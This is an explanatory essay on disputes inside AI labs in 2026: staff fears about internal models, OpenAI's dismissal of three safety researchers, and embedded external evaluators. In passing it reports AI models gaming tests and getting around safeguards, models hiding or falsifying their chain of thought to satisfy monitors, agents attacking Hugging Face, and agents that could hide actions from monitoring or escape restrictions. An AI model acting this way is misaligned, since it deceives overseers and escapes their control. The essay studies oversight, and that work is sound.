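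Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) claims Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is accurate, Anthropic was taking the risk in the top right cell of the table, where one company slows down and the other continues.

### The November disputes

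On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said the models had become very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests.

The sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models find better ways to cheat, including by getting around safeguards. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

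Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted the companies to use future frontier models only internally, or to stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the matter feared that their leaders would put profit first.

Two dozen people can show that a dispute exists, but not how many of their several thousand colleagues agree with them. Mills also spoke to people outside the companies, and readers can't tell how many of her sources had seen the tests themselves. Some of what they said has support from named people. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them". Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had postponed some releases as well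 as the pretraining run, but he did not confirm that many of his staff considered the models impossible to release safely.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a good answer to the employees who wanted to reserve frontier models for the companies' own use. This restriction would keep the models away from criminals, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test. A company could also keep using an unreleased model to build a stronger one. Customers, journalists and most academics could no longer examine the most capable systems, so the public would depend even more on employees to report what those systems did.

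On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and that the government be able to block the training or release of a dangerous model. He also wanted every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei does not expect voluntary rules to be enough, since "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

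Hours later Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits for the industry two days before Mills's report, so the report probably did not change OpenAI's position. Neither company agreed to stop training frontier models or to keep them all internal. In Congress, Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*), but Congress had passed no new law by early December. The employees who wanted to stop training had therefore won at most a delay, which Anthropic had decided on before they spoke to the press.

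### The objection from Washington

Policymakers have complained to Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal one moment and support it the next. One source close to the administration blamed the researchers, saying they had "neutered" OpenAI and ended its leadership on policy. This is another anonymous opinion, and a White House official told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner.

The complaint still deserves an answer. Legislators who negotiate with a company need to know whether it will keep an agreement. If a few dozen scientists can overturn the agreement afterwards, they have a veto over public policy that no voter gave them. They may also be wrong, and their unusual pay and prospects give them interests of their own.

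Wiblin replies that events now move too fast to wait for legislation, so staff who object loudly are part of a necessary check. Employees do know things that officials don't, but they aren't the only informed people outside management. The testing organisation METR recently examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR was there because Anthropic invited it, and even a good evaluator depends on employees to explain where to look.

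The objection from democracy has much less force against the July letter than against private pressure on executives. Google's protesters wanted to stop their company from doing something an elected government had asked for. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to acquire a power it lacked, and left the government to decide when to use that power. Researchers who privately persuade an executive to abandon an agreement with officials give the public no such choice.

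Company positions would be somewhat unpredictable even if every researcher kept quiet, because a company that bases its positions on its latest models will change those positions when the models surprise it. Late objections from staff add to the unpredictability, and companies are partly to blame for them. OpenAI and Anthropic could show staff a proposed position before taking it to legislators, while it would still be easy to change. Employees who stayed silent then would have less excuse for revolting later.

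## OpenAI's dismissals of staff who had raised concerns, 2024–2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had publicly expressed alarm about AI development. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext and that the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers.

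### Why readable reasoning matters

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text to check whether a model is planning to cheat or get around a restriction. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to make these checks. Their co-authors included Wang and leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

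A company can remove the safeguard by designing a model that reasons less in text and more in internal numbers, which people cannot read. Such a model may be more capable, so a company that rules out the design could fall behind one that does not. Balesni wanted the companies to rule it out together, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. The three researchers later wrote that he was doing "cross-company work" on the subject, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

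### From the proposal to the dismissals

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sending it to him.

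Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt about an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI let the testing organisation METR investigate the attack and made Korbak the main technical contact for METR, which hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. The two exchanged messages on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically. Inside OpenAI, Korbak complained that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outsiders.

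On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the security staff suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies having leaked confidential information to The Information.

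OpenAI had reason to worry about spying at the time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that weeks earlier, police had arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms.

### The two accounts

OpenAI gave its account of the dismissals in a public statement on 9 October and in comments to NPR. Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes the comments. The researchers gave their account in interviews and in posts that The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces.

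| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and Korbak | They broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside group | OpenAI told Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and Korbak that it objected to how he communicated with METR. Korbak says talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She also broke the rules more than once, but her access to an executive's email was not itself the problem | OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened that email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately |
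| Signal | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a normal security precaution |
| Confidential information | There was a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described | They never shared any outside the company |
| Explanation | The company generally keeps employment matters private | They received nothing in writing |
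| Motive | The company does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns | The stated reasons were a pretext |

Both sides could be telling the truth about the documents. Balesni may have removed everything he considered secret and left in something that OpenAI considered secret. Wang's case is harder to understand because her stated offence had nothing to do with METR or Greenblatt. If OpenAI had no problem with her access to the inbox, it presumably objected to how she used it, but it has not said what she did. An investigation into one leak can turn up an unrelated offence, but a company that wanted to remove three critics could also use whatever it found on each of them.

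Privacy is a good reason for OpenAI not to publish its evidence, but it does not explain why the company would refuse to give the three researchers its reasons in writing. With written reasons, the researchers could have answered a specific accusation or published it themselves.

### What happened afterwards

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to board members and several of OpenAI's safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with the wider field. They denied being The Information's source and said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations.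 Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that the company would have said this whether or not it agreed.

He found no comment from OpenAI's current staff apart from the company's own statements. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Fear could explain their silence, but they may also have thought the company was right or not known whom to believe. Among former employees, Pamela Mishkin warned laboratory staff that they could lose their jobs at any moment, and Girish Sastry accused OpenAI of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. In 2023 almost the entire staff signed a letter supporting Sam Altman within days of his firing, but nothing similar seems to have happened for the three researchers.

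On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. Constantin reports that they set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer. The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If so, OpenAI's staff had already raised this risk internally without success, which helps explain why Korbak wanted METR to see more.

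None of the three appears to have sued. California's SB 53 might protect what Balesni told an executive, if he reasonably feared a catastrophe, but it would not protect what he told Greenblatt.

### Aschenbrenner, 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the team that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led. He wrote a memo about how well OpenAI protected its models and algorithms from spies, especially Chinese ones, and sent it to the board after a major security incident. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says that human resources formally warned him for this and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. Before dismissing him in April 2024, OpenAI asked him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and what he had done when the board removed Altman.

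OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. Six months earlier he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and he maintains that it was harmless. He also says OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him rather than just warning him "because of the security memo". That July, a spokeswoman said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner is right, sharing the document was the offence, but OpenAI dismissed him for it because he had written the memo to the board. That would still be retaliation, because a colleague who had shared the same document without writing to the board would have kept his job. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company dismissed Pavel Izmailov at the same time, also for alleged leaking. Izmailov is not known to have complained to the board, so his dismissal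 is some evidence that OpenAI punished leaks severely whoever was responsible. But the comparison is limited, because outsiders do not know what he shared and, like Aschenbrenner, he had worked on the superalignment team.

### A safety executive, January 2026

In the second case, a senior safety executive objected to a product launch that she considered risky and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI dismissed her within weeks. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with these concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues recount the case to argue for stronger whistleblower laws, but concede that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

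The alleged offences of Aschenbrenner, Balesni and Korbak arose from the same work as their complaints, since all three talked to outsiders about safety. The executive's alleged offence was unrelated to her complaint. If the accusation is true, OpenAI had a duty to the male employee to act, whatever objections she had raised, and to keep the details private. If it is false, she has lost her job and part of her reputation, and OpenAI probably has the evidence that could clear her.

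### How far a dismissal should change an observer's mind

Whether a dismissal soon after a complaint is good evidence of retaliation depends largely on what happens to people who engage in the same conduct but haven't complained, though many people treat such a dismissal as proof.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A researcher who has complained about safety uses an unapproved app to message an outside expert, and her company dismisses her. Beforehand, an observer thought there was a 20% chance that the company punishes critics. A company that does would dismiss a critic for this offence 60% of the time. A company that doesn't would dismiss her at the same rate as anyone else who did it, which we can call *b*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the company punishes critics is now

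(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × *b*)

A company that punishes critics would have dismissed some of them anyway. Replacing the 0.6 on the top line with 0.6 − *b* gives the chance that this researcher would have kept her job if she had not complained.

| Rate at which non-complainers lose their jobs for the same conduct (*b*) | Chance that the company punishes critics | Chance that the complaint cost her the job |
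|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 4% |
| 10% | 60% | 50% |
| 2% | 88% | 85% |

Her dismissal is almost no evidence of retaliation if the company dismisses half of the people who break this rule, but retaliation is by far the more likely explanation if it dismisses only one in fifty.

Outsiders rarely know *b*, and the dismissed employee may not know it either, because companies do not tell staff how they disciplined others. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's investigators questioned people besides the three. If some of them had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, the suspicion of retaliation would be much stronger. OpenAI has this information and could show it to an independent reviewer without publishing anyone's name.

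Outsiders may also be wrong about what the dismissed staff did. Few companies would dismiss a good researcher just for using Signal, so anyone who thinks that was the whole offence will choose a low *b*. OpenAI says there was other misconduct. If that undisclosed misconduct was serious, *b* is high and the dismissals were ordinary discipline.

The timing of Korbak's dismissal is weaker evidence than it seems that he was dismissed for raising concerns. He had been raising them for months, and if someone complains every month, any dismissal will come within a month of a complaint, whatever the reason for it. He had also posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so, which OpenAI evidently tolerated for a while. The timing would be better evidence in the executive's case if she seldom objected to launches, but nobody has reported how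 often she did.

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. A series of such dismissals is stronger evidence than one, but weaker than it looks, because journalists report the dismissals of critics and ignore most others. Even a fair employer with thousands of staff would therefore appear to dismiss mainly critics. Still, an observer could reasonably start with a higher estimate after Aschenbrenner's case and the executive's. If that estimate is 40%, the 60% in the middle row becomes 80%. But nobody outside OpenAI can put a reliable figure on the October dismissals without knowing *b*.

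### Secrets that an outsider may need to see

A laboratory has a duty to keep its model designs from reckless competitors, and some safety staff, as Aschenbrenner did, want stricter secrecy than their employers do. But a researcher who thinks executives under commercial pressure will not restrain themselves may believe that only outside scrutiny is likely to work.

The two duties conflict most directly over the subject that worried Balesni and Korbak. An outside expert can hardly judge whether a new design will hide a model's reasoning without learning something about the design, which is the information a competitor would most like to steal.

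Balesni's answer was to remove the sensitive parts himself. That is reasonable for one careful person with permission to talk. If hundreds of researchers did the same, however, the least careful would sooner or later send out something dangerous. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it is a good reason for a second person to check what leaves the company. The three researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess". The following rules would let the company and its researchers meet most of both duties:

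- The company publishes to its staff a list of approved evaluators. It states what employees may tell them freely, what needs permission and what they may not share.
- Staff use a messaging system that the company provides and that keeps a record. Disappearing messages protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also leave an innocent researcher unable to prove what she sent. Someone outside management could hold the record and release it only for a formal investigation.
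- A named person answers doubtful cases within a day or two. The company does not punish anyone who follows the answer, even if it turns out to be wrong.
- If managers refuse to show something to an evaluator, a researcher can ask the board's safety committee to let one vetted expert see it under a confidentiality agreement.
- Before the company dismisses anyone who has worked with evaluators, the committee reads the written reasons and checks how the company treated other people for the same conduct.

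Under such rules, Balesni's permission would have been on file and Korbak would have had an approved way to reach Greenblatt. If either had still broken the rules, OpenAI could have shown it. Only the last rule might have helped Wang. The rules would slow down some conversations and add work for a committee of part-time directors. A researcher would still face the original dilemma if the committee refused to let anyone look.

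### Outside researchers on the inside

Laboratories have also started to bring outsiders in as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because criminals could use some of it and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

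OpenAI ran a pilot review with researchers from METR and Redwood between 21 July and 11 August 2026, on terms given in the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 15 October, Anthropic's agreement with METR was announced. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe it. In November, OpenAI began a longer arrangement with Apollo Research, which describes it in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

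| | OpenAI, summer pilot | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One each from METR and Redwood | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and devices that stayed on the premises | Offices, company hardware and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Training, tests and internal use of models, within agreed limits |
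| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Without prior approval, but Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Public reports |
| May evaluators reveal the limits? | They could not disclose the redactions | Yes, and they may say whether they think a redaction was justified | Yes |

In the summer pilot, the two evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and a way for its Codex coding agents to escape security restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. No employee had to risk their job to reveal these problems, but the public got only a summary and could not learn what OpenAI had removed from it.

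METR's separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also limited. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing a report that the company had dictated the investigation's terms and provided data on only one week of the operation.

Anthropic's terms, which the company compares to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks, are better on paper, but an early result was less encouraging. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment it could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the categories it had announced three weeks before, perhaps because the work began under different terms. METR could still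 publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. But it also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most want to check.

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's November programme involves Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations but argued that they have less access than employees do. OpenAI published protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, including a section on discussions with employees, a subject on which the dismissed researchers had asked for clear rules.

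### Whether a researcher still needs to speak out

Embedded evaluators reduce the need for individual disclosure in many ordinary cases. A tester who learns that her lead has dropped a test can tell an embedded METR evaluator, who can look at the records without her copying anything. Anthropic encourages this and has told staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Because she gives up so little by telling METR, she has a much stronger duty to do that than to contact a journalist.

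The arrangement helps less with the danger that Balesni and Korbak feared. Anthropic tells employees not to share certain categories of information with METR, and Hindustan Times reports that these include model architectures because of the high risk of leaks. An Anthropic researcher who believed that a new design would hide a model's reasoning would have to leave the design out of any report to METR.

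Six evaluators also cannot read everything that several thousand employees produce, and they will hear little from staff who believe that talking to them is dangerous. Whatever its real reasons, OpenAI dismissed its main technical contact with METR and told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR. The company's new assessors will probably find his former colleagues more guarded, at least until OpenAI explains what he did wrong.

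An evaluator's right to reveal that a company has withheld something is important because a regulator can demand documents but has to know which ones to ask for. An evaluator who is allowed to say "the company removed our evidence on monitoring" can show the regulator where to start. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attacks, he complained that the company had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent. If an evaluator is not allowed to see the evidence or say that it is missing, an employee who has seen it may be the only person able to warn anyone.
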